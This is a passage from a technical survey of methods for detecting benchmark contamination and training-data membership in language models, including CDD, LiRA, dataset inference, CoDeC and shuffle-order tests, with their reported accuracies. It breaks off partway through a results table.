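*Generalization or Memorization* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Contamination Detection via output Distribution (CDD), a detector that needs no probabilities. It relies on the assumption that a model will repeatedly give nearly the same answer to a question it has memorised, even when its answers are sampled. The amount of variation depends on the temperature $T$, a setting that raises each candidate token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Temperatures below 1 shift probability towards the likelier tokens, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely one.

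For each question, CDD works as follows:

1. Generate one greedy answer $s_0$, at temperature 0.
2. Sample $n = 50$ answers $s_1, \dots, s_n$ at temperature 0.8.
3. Compute the edit distance $\text{ED}(s_i, s_0)$ between each sample and the greedy answer. This is the smallest number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other.
4. Compute the peakedness, which is the share of samples within a tolerance of the greedy answer:

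$$\text{Peak} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{ED}(s_i, s_0) \le 0.05\, l\,\big]$$

5. Flag the question as contaminated if the peakedness is above 0.01.

Here $l$ is the length of the longest sample, capped at 100 tokens, so the tolerance is at most five edits. For example, if every word is one token, "she pays 12 dollars" and "so she pays 15 dollars" are two edits apart, because one word is added and one is replaced.

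Suppose an auditor takes ten samples and the longest has 40 tokens, so a sample counts as close if its distance is at most two edits. If the distances for one question are 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 5, 11, 14, 20 and 23, five samples are close and the peakedness is 0.5. If the smallest distance for another question is 6, its peakedness is 0. With the usual 50 samples, a single close sample gives a peakedness of 0.02, which is enough to flag a question.

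Dong and colleagues compare the samples with the model's greedy answer because it is likely to reproduce whatever solution the model memorised. Comparing them with the benchmark's own answer would miss a model that had memorised a different solution.

They tested CDD on 2,224 cases, each pairing a benchmark item with a model that had or had not trained on it. The models had about 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned two of them on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and two on GSM8K, using either the original items or rewritten ones with different solutions. They trained for up to 20 passes and varied the learning rate and the amount of other data.

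| AUC | Programming | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the benchmark's answer | 0.491 | 0.699 |
| Min-K% of the benchmark's answer | 0.565 | 0.698 |
| CDD | 0.761 | 0.846 |

CDD's advantage was clearest on the rewritten items, where the benchmark's answer differed from the one in the training data. The test probably also put perplexity at a disadvantage by pooling results from many models, since a perplexity that is low for one model can be ordinary for another.

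### Memorised items without concentrated answers

CDD works only if exposure makes a model's answers more alike, and Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, found that exposure often doesn't have this effect. Sela fine-tuned Pythia models of 70 to 410 million parameters on data that included benchmark items, either by updating all the weights or with LoRA, which trains only small added matrices. The table shows detection accuracy on GSM8K, first for CDD and then for perplexity, using the largest model after three passes through the data. Guessing would score 0.50.

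| Trainable weights | 1 copy | 5 copies | 10 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 million (LoRA) | 0.50 / 0.58 | 0.50 / 0.63 | 0.51 / 0.78 |
| 25 million (LoRA) | 0.50 / 0.75 | 0.59 / 1.00 | 0.92 / 1.00 |
| 405 million (all) | 0.50 / 1.00 | 0.51 / 1.00 | 0.96 / 1.00 |

Training with the fewest trainable weights and ten copies lowered the loss from 2.35 to 1.26, yet the model's answers to contaminated questions still varied. For one such question, about how many crayons a girl had, its greedy answer was 42 and a sampled answer was 38, while the fully fine-tuned model reproduced the benchmark's solution word for word both times. Changing CDD's tolerance, temperature or number of samples did not fix its failures.

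Sela attributes the conflict with the original results to the number of trainable weights. The smallest LoRA setting would train about 4 million weights in a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 98,000 in the smallest Pythia model. This cannot be the whole explanation, because on MATH, CDD stayed at 0.51 even with all 405 million weights trainable and ten copies, while perplexity reached 0.98. Sela does not claim that the results extend to larger models.

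### Concentrated answers without memorisation

Repeated answers can also be similar for reasons other than exposure. Fu and colleagues warn that CDD can produce false positives on multiple-choice questions, where the output has little room to vary. Short and easy questions have the same problem. The table below uses invented probabilities for a model that has never seen the questions, and assumes that each token in the greedy answer is equally likely to be sampled.

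| Answer | Chance of each greedy token | Share of exact copies | Chance of at least one in 50 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One letter | 0.60 | 60% | Nearly 100% |
| 10 tokens | 0.80 | 11% | 99.7% |
| 100 tokens, easy | 0.95 | 0.6% | 26% |
| 100 tokens, hard | 0.80 | Nearly 0 | Nearly 0 |

Dong and colleagues use the calculation in the third row to argue that identical answers are extremely improbable without memorisation. That is true of any one sample, but at its default threshold CDD flags a question if just one of 50 samples is a copy. About a quarter of such unseen questions would therefore be false positives, and more once near copies are counted too.

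A lower temperature makes this worse. Suppose a 20-token answer has two candidates at each position, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The model would repeat its greedy answer in about 1% of samples at temperature 1, 4% at temperature 0.8 and 54% at temperature 0.4. An auditor who cannot control a commercial chatbot's temperature could mistake repetition caused by a low setting for memorisation.

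Later training can also make a model's repeated answers to a question more alike. Preference tuning, for example, could have this effect on new questions if it teaches the model a uniform style. Tao and colleagues found a similar effect from reinforcement learning, which lowered token entropy on clean questions as well as contaminated ones. Their detector, Self-Critique, therefore does not rely on low entropy alone. On questions used in reinforcement learning, CDD averaged an AUC of only 0.51 for one model and 0.50 for another.

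Dong and colleagues tried to rule out some of these explanations when they applied CDD to two versions of ChatGPT. Their rule was much stricter and flagged a problem only if more than 20% of the samples matched the greedy answer exactly. On HumanEval, it flagged 24% of the problems for the older version and 41% for the newer one. It flagged none of 90 easy programming problems published after the stated end of ChatGPT's training data. They also rewrote HumanEval by changing the function signatures and examples and translating the instructions into German, French and Chinese. The share of flagged problems fell to 10% and 11%, and they take this as evidence that the problems' difficulty does not explain the original result.

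These controls make contamination more plausible, but ChatGPT's answers to HumanEval may have varied less because those problems were easier for it. It solved only 6% to 8% of the new problems, compared with 61% to 72% of HumanEval, and a model's answers should vary more on problems it cannot solve. Rewriting HumanEval also lowered the success rate, to between 43% and 47%, which could mean that ChatGPT had memorised the originals or that the translated versions were harder for it. New problems in English that ChatGPT solved about as often as HumanEval would be a better comparison.

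## Do the scores detect exposure in pretrained models?

Researchers built most of these scores to find texts from a model's pretraining data. A fair test requires members and non-members that differ only in exposure, and few developers publish enough information to assemble them. The Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, are an exception. They all trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, but not on its randomly chosen test portion.

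### Near-chance results on the Pile

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) took members from the Pile's training portion and non-members from its test portion. They removed non-members that largely duplicated training text, cut each text to at most 200 words, and applied five detectors. The table shows the AUCs for the largest model, which was trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile.

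| Source of the texts | Loss | Min-K% | zlib score | Neighbours | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.517 | 0.524 | 0.520 | 0.579 |
| Web pages | 0.516 | 0.521 | 0.517 | 0.514 | 0.582 |
| Medical papers | 0.506 | 0.512 | 0.506 | 0.497 | 0.559 |
| Scientific preprints | 0.527 | 0.530 | 0.521 | 0.519 | 0.555 |
| Generated maths problems | 0.485 | 0.495 | 0.481 | 0.475 | 0.512 |
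| Hacker News discussions | 0.518 | 0.533 | 0.512 | 0.515 | 0.565 |
| GitHub code | 0.678 | 0.683 | 0.690 | 0.660 | 0.559 |
| Whole Pile | 0.513 | 0.521 | 0.515 | 0.511 | 0.558 |

On everything except GitHub code, the four scores that use no reference model are within 0.04 of guessing. Subtracting a reference model's loss helps a little, as expected if differences in predictability between texts hide the trace of exposure. But the reference model in the table is the best of several, and most of the others did poorly. Detection improved slightly with model size. On the whole Pile, the result for the reference score rose from 0.511 with 160 million parameters to 0.558 with 12 billion.

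Duan and colleagues attribute the weak results to the size of the corpus, the small number of passes over it, and the text that members and non-members share. To study the effect of size, they tested checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. They took each checkpoint's members from the previous 100 steps, so that all of them were equally recent. Detection started near chance, improved quickly over the first few thousand steps, and then declined as training continued. One model, with 2.8 billion parameters, stayed near chance throughout. In another family of models, trained on the same kind of text for different numbers of passes, the AUC rose roughly in proportion to that number.

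In this test, an average of 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in a non-member Wikipedia article also occurred somewhere in the training data. The average was 41.0% for medical papers and 76.9% for GitHub code. The model may therefore have trained on many of a non-member's phrases, even though it did not train on the whole document.

Detection improved when Duan and colleagues kept only non-members with at most 20% overlap with the training data. The AUC of Min-K% on medical papers rose from 0.512 to 0.792, and the zlib score's AUC on GitHub code rose from 0.690 to 0.908. This could mean that overlap had been hiding the trace of exposure. But, as they acknowledge, the filter also keeps the non-members that least resemble the training data. Such texts would have a high loss anyway.

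Later evidence favours the second explanation. In *SoK*, a review of how researchers test these detectors, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier on the words in each text. The classifier never queried Pythia, but its AUC was 0.783 on the filtered medical papers and 0.860 on the filtered code. On GitHub code with the milder filter, which removed only near-duplicates, its AUC was 0.679, about the same as that of the loss in the table. On unfiltered code from the Pile, it was 0.507. The one apparent success in the table may therefore come from the choice of non-members.

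Shared text also makes it less clear what counts as a member. Duan and colleagues replaced 5% of the tokens in some members with similar tokens, and set a loss threshold that flagged 10% of non-members. The threshold flagged only 2.3% of the edited Wikipedia texts and 2.5% of the edited preprints. The edited texts looked less like members than texts the model had never seen, because the substitutions raised the loss by more than exposure had lowered it. This is a problem for contamination audits, because contamination includes close versions of a benchmark question, and the auditor's copy may not match the one in the training data.

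### Testing other signs of exposure

The detectors in that study all rely on the probability of the text. Fu and colleagues sorted the methods in their review by what each assumes about a model that has seen an item, and found eight categories:

| Assumption | What should happen if the model has seen the item |
|---|---|
| Absolute probability | Its probability is above a threshold that unseen items do not reach |
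| Comparison with a similar item | It is much more probable than an unseen near copy |
| Comparison with another model | It is much more probable than under a model that has not seen it |
| Verbatim memorisation | The model completes it word for word from its beginning |
| Key information | The model can fill in a missing name, date or other detail |
| Generation variation | Sampled continuations of its beginning are much alike |
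| Metadata | The model can produce items from the dataset's name and format |
| Answer change | The model scores much higher on the dataset than on an altered version |

They tested absolute probability, verbatim memorisation and generation variation. They chose the last two because these were unchecked in earlier work and need no reference model or altered dataset. They measured absolute probability with perplexity and Min-K%. They measured memorisation by how many of a text's tokens were among the model's 5, 15 or 25 most likely candidates, and variation by the entropy over those candidates. This is a form of token entropy, so the result does not directly test CDD, which compares whole answers.

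With up to 1,000 seen and 1,000 unseen texts from each source, none of the measures worked well on pretraining data. Averaged over all the measures, the AUC for Pythia-6.9B was between 0.490 and 0.518, depending on the source. For OLMo-2-7B on mathematical code, it was between 0.490 and 0.533. The same measures worked much better on some fine-tuned models. The perplexity of the first 200 tokens had an AUC of 0.994 on one medical dataset, but only 0.589 on another dataset with the same model. So the failure on pretraining data does not mean that the measures can never detect exposure.

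Exposure was hard to detect from perplexity because any average effect it had was far smaller than the differences between texts. Under Pythia-6.9B, seen preprints had an average perplexity of 7.9 and unseen ones 8.0, while the standard deviation within each group was almost 4.

Fu and colleagues then took the seen and unseen texts from different sources. When the seen texts came from a source the model predicts easily and the unseen ones from a harder source, perplexity separated them well. When they swapped the sources, perplexity ranked most unseen texts above the seen ones. The result depended much more on the kind of text than on exposure.

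### When members are older than non-members

A difference in date can have the same effect as a difference in source. In test sets such as WikiMIA, the members date from before a model was trained and the non-members from afterwards. Newer texts mention newer events, people and products, so they may be harder for a model to predict whether or not it trained on the older ones. Any score that reflects this difficulty will appear to detect exposure.

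Duan and colleagues measured the effect by replacing their Wikipedia non-members with articles created from August 2023 onwards, more than three years after the members. The 12-billion-parameter model's exposure to the members had not changed, but the AUC of the loss rose from 0.516 to 0.680, and that of the reference score from 0.579 to 0.796.

In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tested how well "blind" methods, which look only at the text and don't use the model, do on such tests. The table compares these methods with the best published detector on each of eight test sets, using AUC or the true-positive rate (TPR) at a fixed false-positive rate.

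| Test set | Measure | Best detector | Blind method |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA (book excerpts) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Wikipedia, split by date | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Preprints, split by date | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| Preprints, all earlier months against one | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Preprints, one month against the next | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
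| LAION-MI (images with captions) | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg books | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |

Some of the blind methods are very simple rules about dates. On WikiMIA, one rule called a passage a member if it mentioned no date from 2023 or later. It identified 52.3% of members at a 5% false-positive rate, more than the best detector did. For preprints, the rule called a paper a member if it cited nothing from 2022 or later, and it identified 10.6% of members with no false positives.

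Matching the dates did not always remove the difference. All the Project Gutenberg books were first published between 1850 and 1910, but the website had added the non-members later, after changing the format of its prefaces. A link ending in ".html" instead of ".htm" helped identify them. In LAION-MI, the non-members' captions had been machine-translated into English, so they lacked certain foreign letters and special spaces found in the members' captions.

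Most of the blind methods learned from labelled members and non-members, which the detectors usually do not have, so losing to them does not show that a detector is useless. Some of the margins are also tiny. On BookMIA, which Shi and colleagues used to set their threshold for GPT-3, the blind AUC fell from 0.914 to 0.803, below the detector's 0.880, when no author appeared in both the classifier's training and test data. Even without proof that the detectors relied on dates, the blind results matter, because if the text alone reveals which examples are members, a high score on the test set cannot show that the model's outputs do too.

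Shihab and colleagues require a blind check before any contamination audit, in which a text-only classifier must fail to separate members from non-members. Six of their own comparisons failed this check because the two groups came from different corpora. They also cite a study of 25 models in which only 201 of 335 audit outcomes were correct, partly because distribution shift caused false positives.

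### How to build a fair test

Meeus and colleagues found at least ten new detectors proposed in 2024, mostly tested on data collected after the model's release. They considered four ways to make the tests more reliable.

The most direct approach is a random split made before training, like the Pile's. On that split, their word classifier performed close to chance for most sources. They tested eleven scores on Pythia-6.9B, using six sources from the mildly filtered version, and none had an AUC above 0.54 on any source. Newer methods did no better than old ones. SURP, for instance, had reached an AUC of 0.868 on WikiMIA with another model, but its AUC on these sources was between 0.492 and 0.522.

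Another option is to insert unique artificial sequences into the training data and generate similar ones as non-members. CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, was trained on 3 trillion tokens that included such sequences. With 10 copies of a sequence, the loss had an AUC of 0.509 and a reference score had an AUC of 0.542. With 1,000 copies, the AUCs were 0.592 and 0.704. In the Hubble experiments, 64 copies of a benchmark question were enough for almost perfect detection, but that model was six times larger and was trained on a sixth as much text.

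Researchers can also fine-tune a model on a random half of a dataset. This takes little compute and gives a clean comparison between detectors, but the results may not hold for pretraining.

If none of these is possible, researchers can try to correct for the shift in existing data. One method uses texts from just before and just after the training cutoff. Meeus and colleagues compared preprints from February and March 2023 for a model whose data ended between the two months. Their word classifier fell to 0.534, and the detectors were also close to chance. Even one month can matter, though. Das and colleagues found the terms "GPT-4" and "iccvfinalcopy", a formatting command in a conference's paper template, about 25 times more often in the March papers. The method also requires a known cutoff and plenty of text from both sides of it, so it can't be used on a benchmark whose questions all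 appeared on the same day.

### Members and non-members from either side of a checkpoint

Randomly split training and test portions can stop matching if developers remove duplicates from only one of them. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rare document with two copies. If both are in the training portion, deduplication removes one, but if both are in the test portion, both remain unless they also match something in the training portion. Removing duplicates from the whole collection before splitting it would avoid the problem, but nobody can do this after the model has been trained.

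Their alternative separates members from non-members by the order of training. Because developers shuffle the data before training, the texts before a given step should resemble the texts after it. Wang and colleagues took Pythia checkpoints from step 97,000, near the end of the first pass through the data. They drew members from the steps before the checkpoint and non-members from the next 1,500 steps, whose texts were not yet used in training. They did the same with OLMo-7B at step 400,000. Both groups went through the same processing, and neither is systematically newer.

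The table shows the AUCs, with ranges across five Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For the blind classifiers, the ranges are across four ways of representing the text.

| Method | Pythia | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Blind classifiers | 0.490–0.505 | 0.491–0.496 |
| Loss | 0.506–0.513 | 0.505 |
| Min-K% | 0.489–0.502 | 0.504 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.489–0.499 | 0.490 |
| zlib score | 0.499–0.500 | 0.499 |
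| ReCaLL | 0.487–0.498 | 0.521 |

The blind classifiers found no difference between the groups, and no detector did significantly better than chance. Each AUC has a standard error of about 0.013, so the test could easily miss a detector whose true AUC is 0.01 or 0.02 above chance. The results are therefore consistent with the earlier study, in which the loss did slightly better than chance on most of the Pile's sources. Wang and colleagues did not test a reference model, the approach that did best in that study. They also used random stretches of the corpus, and they note that detectors may still succeed on particular kinds of text.

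The method requires public training data, saved checkpoints and the exact training order. It can therefore compare detectors on open models, but it cannot provide the clean non-members that an auditor of a closed model needs.

### Better results from many reference models

*Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* tests whether a much better baseline would improve detection. The researchers trained over 4,000 models similar to GPT-2, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on random parts of C4, a filtered web corpus. They applied LiRA, which compares the audited model's loss on each text with the losses of reference models, some trained on that text and some not. Most attacks used 128 reference models, about half of them trained on any given text. Members and non-members came from the same random sampling, so differences in date or source could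 not explain the results.

Each audited model made one pass through about 20 tokens per parameter:

| Parameters (millions) | 10 | 85 | 140 | 302 | 489 | 604 | 1,018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.592 | 0.699 | 0.678 | 0.689 | 0.547 | 0.654 | 0.553 |

All of these are better than chance, so a single pass leaves a detectable trace on at least some texts. But none reaches 0.7, and they don't rise or fall steadily with model size. When the amount of training data was fixed instead of increasing with the model, larger models were consistently easier to audit.

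Repeating the training data made members easier to detect, as it had for simpler scores. On a model with 44 million parameters, LiRA's AUC was 0.620 after one pass through the data and 0.744 after two passes through half the data, which is the same total amount of training. On a larger model, it reached 0.797 after ten passes. These gains did not extend to very low false-positive rates, where LiRA sometimes identified fewer members after more passes.

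Few auditors have the resources to train so many reference models, and using fewer gives a weaker result. On the 140-million-parameter model, LiRA had an AUC of 0.594 with four reference models and 0.678 with 128. Doubling the number to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%, so more computing power would not have helped much.

LiRA's verdicts on single texts were also unstable. The researchers retrained models with different random seeds, which changed the order of the data, and checked whether LiRA gave the same answer for the same text. For many texts, its decisions were statistically indistinguishable from a coin flip, so some of its correct answers were luck. Even among the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as the most likely members for one model, 287 were non-members. An AUC of 0.68 measures how well LiRA ranks a large group of texts, and is weak evidence that a model was trained on any one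 question.

### Poor methods or faint traces?

Simple scores such as the loss miss some of the evidence of exposure in a model's outputs, and better baselines capture more of it. On the Pile, a single reference model raised the AUC from 0.513 to 0.558, and LiRA reached almost 0.7 on models that had seen each text once.

The gap between the two sets of experiments also reflects how much text the models trained on. The LiRA models trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The Pythia models had trained on nearly 200 billion tokens by step 97,000, at about 2 million tokens per step. That is roughly 70 tokens per parameter for the largest model in *CheckMIABench* and well over 2,000 for the smallest. More text per parameter tends to weaken the trace of each item, so LiRA might do worse on the Pythia models too. Nobody has tested this, because the reference models would cost too much.

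Even with a very good baseline, exposure is hard to detect because it changes the loss on a text only slightly, and the loss also varies between training runs. Suppose that the losses of exposed and unexposed models follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that exposure lowers the loss by the same number of standard deviations for every text. An AUC of 0.70 then corresponds to a drop of about 0.74 standard deviations, and an AUC of 0.55 to a drop of only 0.18. The two distributions overlap so much that an auditor with only one copy of the model cannot tell whether a low loss comes from exposure or from chance.

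LiRA's performance is not a strict upper limit on detection, because LiRA reduces each text to its average loss. A method that combined many reference models with the pattern of losses across tokens might find more. But no detector can find exposure that leaves the outputs unchanged. Shihab and colleagues state formally that if seen and unseen items produce the same distribution of outputs, any test's false-positive and false-negative rates add up to 1, as they do for guessing. A model may also learn something useful from an item without keeping a trace of that item, so failing to detect exposure does not prove that the benchmark score is sound.

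These near-chance results mostly concern texts that appeared once or a few times in a very large corpus. Popular benchmark questions may have many copies on the web, which would make them easier to detect. But they are often shorter than the texts in these tests, and LiRA's most confident correct verdicts tended to be on longer texts. For a question with few copies, the evidence is usually too weak to judge that question alone. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that the existing scores can still work on large language models, but only when the auditor combines them over multiple documents.

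## From single items to a verdict on a whole benchmark

Suppose that 20 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions were in a model's training data. A detector with a 25% true-positive rate at a 5% false-positive rate would flag 5 of those 20 questions and 49 of the other 980. Only about one flag in eleven would be correct, even though this detector performs far better than most scores did on pretrained models.

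Counting the flags does not help much either. A clean benchmark of this size would produce 50 flags on average, typically give or take about 7, so 54 is unremarkable. If the model had trained on half of the questions, the detector would flag about 150, far more than chance could plausibly produce. The auditor could then conclude that the benchmark had leaked, even without knowing which questions had.

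Pooling works because chance differences between questions average out. On single questions, a drop in loss of 0.18 standard deviations gives an AUC of only about 0.55. But the average loss over 1,000 questions has a standard error (its typical chance error) of about 0.03 standard deviations, so the same 0.18 drop in all of them would be almost six standard errors. Errors in the baseline do not average out. If the unseen questions an auditor uses for comparison are slightly harder than the benchmark's, a larger sample makes the false signal more significant.

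### Comparing a suspect set with unseen text

Maini and colleagues developed LLM Dataset Inference to pool weak signals. The auditor needs two collections of text from the same distribution: a suspect set that may have been in the training data, and a validation set that the model has certainly not trained on. The procedure has four steps:

1. Split both sets at random into halves A and B.
2. Compute 52 membership scores for every text in the A halves. These include the loss, Min-K%, the zlib score, and comparisons with reference models and with altered copies of the text.
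3. Fit a linear regression that uses the scores to predict whether a text comes from the suspect set (labelled 0) or the validation set (labelled 1).
4. Apply the regression to the B halves, and test whether the suspect texts have a lower average than the validation texts.

The method uses a regression because no single score worked on every kind of text. For instance, comparing a text with a copy containing synonyms worked well on philosophy papers but did worse than guessing on medical abstracts. Fitting the regression on one half of the data and testing it on the other keeps chance patterns in the first half from counting as evidence.

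The null hypothesis is that the model did not train on the suspect set, in which case the two averages should differ only by chance. A t-test compares the difference in averages with the variation among texts and gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the null hypothesis is true. Maini and colleagues reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.1. They repeat the procedure with ten random splits and combine the p-values as $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$, so ten p-values of 0.01 give 0.096, just below the threshold.

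With 1,000 texts from each set, the method detected exposure in all 20 parts of the Pile for Pythia-12B. For more than half of the parts, it needed only about 100 texts. When both sets came from unseen text, the p-value was above 0.1 every time. The Pile is a favourable case because it was split at random. A benchmark's creators could make the method usable by holding back a random sample of their questions, but Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* that data owners do not usually do this.

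They also found that a random split does not always prevent false positives. They collected 1,400 posts by one blogger, shuffled them, and fine-tuned a Pythia model on 450 of them. They ran LLM Dataset Inference on posts outside the training data, with other unseen posts as the validation set. The method gave a false positive whether they took 5 or 25 excerpts from each post, with p-values of 0.002 or less. With five excerpts per post, a classifier given only the text barely distinguished the two sets (AUC 0.52).

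Zhao and colleagues attribute the error to differences in subject and vocabulary between posts. The t-test probably made the error worse, because it treats excerpts from one post as independent even though they share a subject. A reading-comprehension benchmark with several questions about each passage would have the same problem.

### Generating the unseen text

When no suitable unseen text exists, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference generates it. Zhao and colleagues cut the suspect documents into snippets of at most 64 tokens and fine-tune a language model on some of them. They split each remaining snippet in two, give the model the beginning and have it write a new ending. The real endings serve as the suspect set and the generated ones as the validation set.

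Generated text still differs from human writing, so they train two classifiers to tell the real endings from the generated ones. One uses only the text. The other also uses membership scores from the audited model, which should help if that model trained on the real endings. Let $c(x)$ be a classifier's estimate of the probability that ending $x$ is generated. The null hypothesis is that the scores add nothing:

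$$\mathbb{E}\big[c_{\text{comb}}(x_{\text{gen}})-c_{\text{comb}}(x_{\text{real}})\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[c_{\text{text}}(x_{\text{gen}})-c_{\text{text}}(x_{\text{real}})\big]$$

For blog posts from the training data, adding the scores raised the AUC from 0.538 to 0.556 (p = 0.01). For unseen posts, it rose only from 0.538 to 0.539 (p = 0.13).

The scores could also help for a reason unrelated to exposure, since a large language model may detect signs of generated text that a small classifier misses. Zhao and colleagues reduce this risk by counting each score only in the direction that exposure would produce. Exposure lowers the loss on the real endings, whereas the generated endings are usually simpler and so tend to have a lower loss than the real ones.

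With a threshold of 0.05, the method gave the right answer for seen and unseen text from all 16 tested parts of the Pile. But four of the 16 unseen sets had p-values between 0.06 and 0.09, so they would be false positives at the threshold of 0.1 used for LLM Dataset Inference.

The auditor needs the model's token probabilities and enough text to train a generator that imitates it convincingly. Zhao and colleagues first prompted GPT-4 to paraphrase the suspect texts, but a text classifier could distinguish the paraphrases from the originals with an AUC of 0.99, partly because GPT-4 overused words such as "remarkable" and "moreover". Their fine-tuned generator reduced the AUC to 0.52.

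### Adding context from the same benchmark

CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context) needs no unseen text. A model usually predicts a text better after reading similar ones. In *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025) argue that an extra item from the same dataset helps less if the model already knows the dataset's format and style, and may even disrupt memorised sequences.

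For each item $x_i$, the auditor computes the loss on the item alone and again with another random item $c_i$ from the dataset placed before it. The CoDeC score is the share of items on which the context raises the loss:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{loss}(x_i \mid c_i) > \text{loss}(x_i)\big]$$

If the context raises the loss on 850 of 1,000 questions, the score is 85%. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning sign. They recommend comparing several models on the same dataset because some unseen datasets scored as high as 60%, though most scored below 20%.

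CoDeC has no formal null hypothesis. An auditor can calculate a confidence interval for the score but cannot say what a clean model would have scored. An untrained model scores about 50%, because the context changes its predictions at random. A very diverse dataset can also score near 50%, since one of its items may be little help in predicting the next.

Across 13 models, CoDeC separated training datasets from unseen ones with an AUC of 0.999, compared with 0.757 for the loss and 0.896 for the zlib score. But the training datasets included parts of pretraining corpora, while the unseen ones included recent benchmarks, news and websites, so the result may partly reflect the kind of text. A fine-tuning experiment avoids this problem by comparing the same dataset before and after training. Fine-tuning raised the CoDeC score above 90% for every dataset and model tested.

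A model fine-tuned on MMLU also got high CoDeC scores on MMLU questions it had not trained on, so CoDeC detects familiarity with a benchmark's distribution. Training on half of MuSR raised accuracy on the other half, so detecting this familiarity can be useful, but a high score does not show that the test questions were in the training data. The score also depends on formatting, since adding labels that were absent from the training copy, such as "Question:", lowered it even for datasets the model had trained on.

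### Looking for a preferred order

Benchmarks usually circulate as files with the questions in a fixed order. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses this order to detect contamination. A model trained on the file may have learned this order, and may therefore give it a higher probability than a shuffled one.

The null hypothesis is that the model is independent of the benchmark file. The test also requires the questions to be exchangeable, which means that the creators could equally well have put them in any other order. Under these conditions, the published order is no more likely to have a high probability than a random one. The auditor computes the log-probability of the whole benchmark in the published order and in $n$ random orders. If $k$ of the random orders are more probable, the p-value is

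$$\hat{p} = \frac{k+1}{n+1}$$

If three of 99 random orders are more probable than the published one, the p-value is 0.04. With $n$ shuffles, the p-value can't be below $1/(n+1)$, so very strong evidence requires a huge number of shuffles. A faster version divides the file into blocks, perhaps 50, and shuffles the questions within each block. It subtracts the average log-probability of the shuffled versions from that of the original block, then uses a t-test to check whether the average difference across blocks is above zero.

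This test solves the baseline problem because it compares different orders of the same questions. Date, topic and difficulty are the same in every order, so they cannot cause a false positive. The auditor needs probabilities for long stretches of text, but no unseen questions.

The guarantee fails if the order of the questions is not arbitrary, for example because they are numbered or near-duplicates are next to each other. MMLU consists of many separate files, and the test flagged 14 of them for models that could not have trained on them, because one model had trained only on medical text and the others predated MMLU. Oren and colleagues excluded the 14 files from their audit.

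The test's sensitivity was measured on a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 20.2 billion tokens, mostly from Wikipedia, with known numbers of copies of several test sets mixed in. The block version missed all three test sets that appeared once, with p-values of 0.16, 0.46 and 0.48. Detection became reliable at around four copies. At ten copies, the p-values were $2 \times 10^{-11}$ or lower, even though the test sets had only about 1,000 questions each.

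The test detects copies of the file in its published order and little else. It would miss single questions scattered across web pages, or fine-tuning on the questions in random order. When Oren and colleagues audited five open models on eight benchmarks, they found little evidence of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a set of science questions, and they consider even this borderline because they ran so many tests.

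### Audits of models with known training data

Most of these methods did well in the papers that introduced them. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested LLM Dataset Inference, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference and CoDeC under more realistic conditions on 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters, some of them trained in several stages. Only 201 of the 335 verdicts were correct.

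They began with the Pile but took only 2,000 documents from each of four parts, to imitate the size of a benchmark. They audited four Pythia models, which gave 16 cases with seen text and 16 with unseen text:

| Method | Seen sets detected | Unseen sets correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 12 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 0 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| CoDeC | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

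CoDeC flagged every set, so its perfect detection of seen sets is little evidence that it can distinguish seen text from unseen text. For proceedings of the European Parliament, it scored text in the training data at 92% to 97% and text outside it at 96% to 98%.

Post-Hoc Dataset Inference failed because the generator had too little text to learn from. Zarzecki and colleagues diagnosed this with the text-only classifier, which distinguished real endings from generated ones with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.90. When the text alone separates the endings this well, adding membership scores can hardly help, whether or not the model trained on the real endings. With a generator trained on nearly the full Pile subsets, the text-only AUC fell to between 0.51 and 0.57, and the method detected 7 of the 16 seen sets and flagged none of the 16 unseen ones. An auditor can run the same check before interpreting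 a p-value, but if the text-only AUC is high, most benchmarks are too small to provide much more text for training the generator.

A second experiment used three sizes of OLMo 2, whose post-training data included the training questions of GSM8K but not its test questions. According to Zarzecki and colleagues, the models had not trained on the training or test questions of MMLU or of DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark. The table shows how many of the three models each method flagged. CoDeC scores between 60% and 80% count as unclear.

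| Questions | In training? | LLM Dataset Inference | Post-Hoc | CoDeC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, training split | Yes | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| GSM8K, test split | No | 0 | too few questions | 2, 1 unclear |
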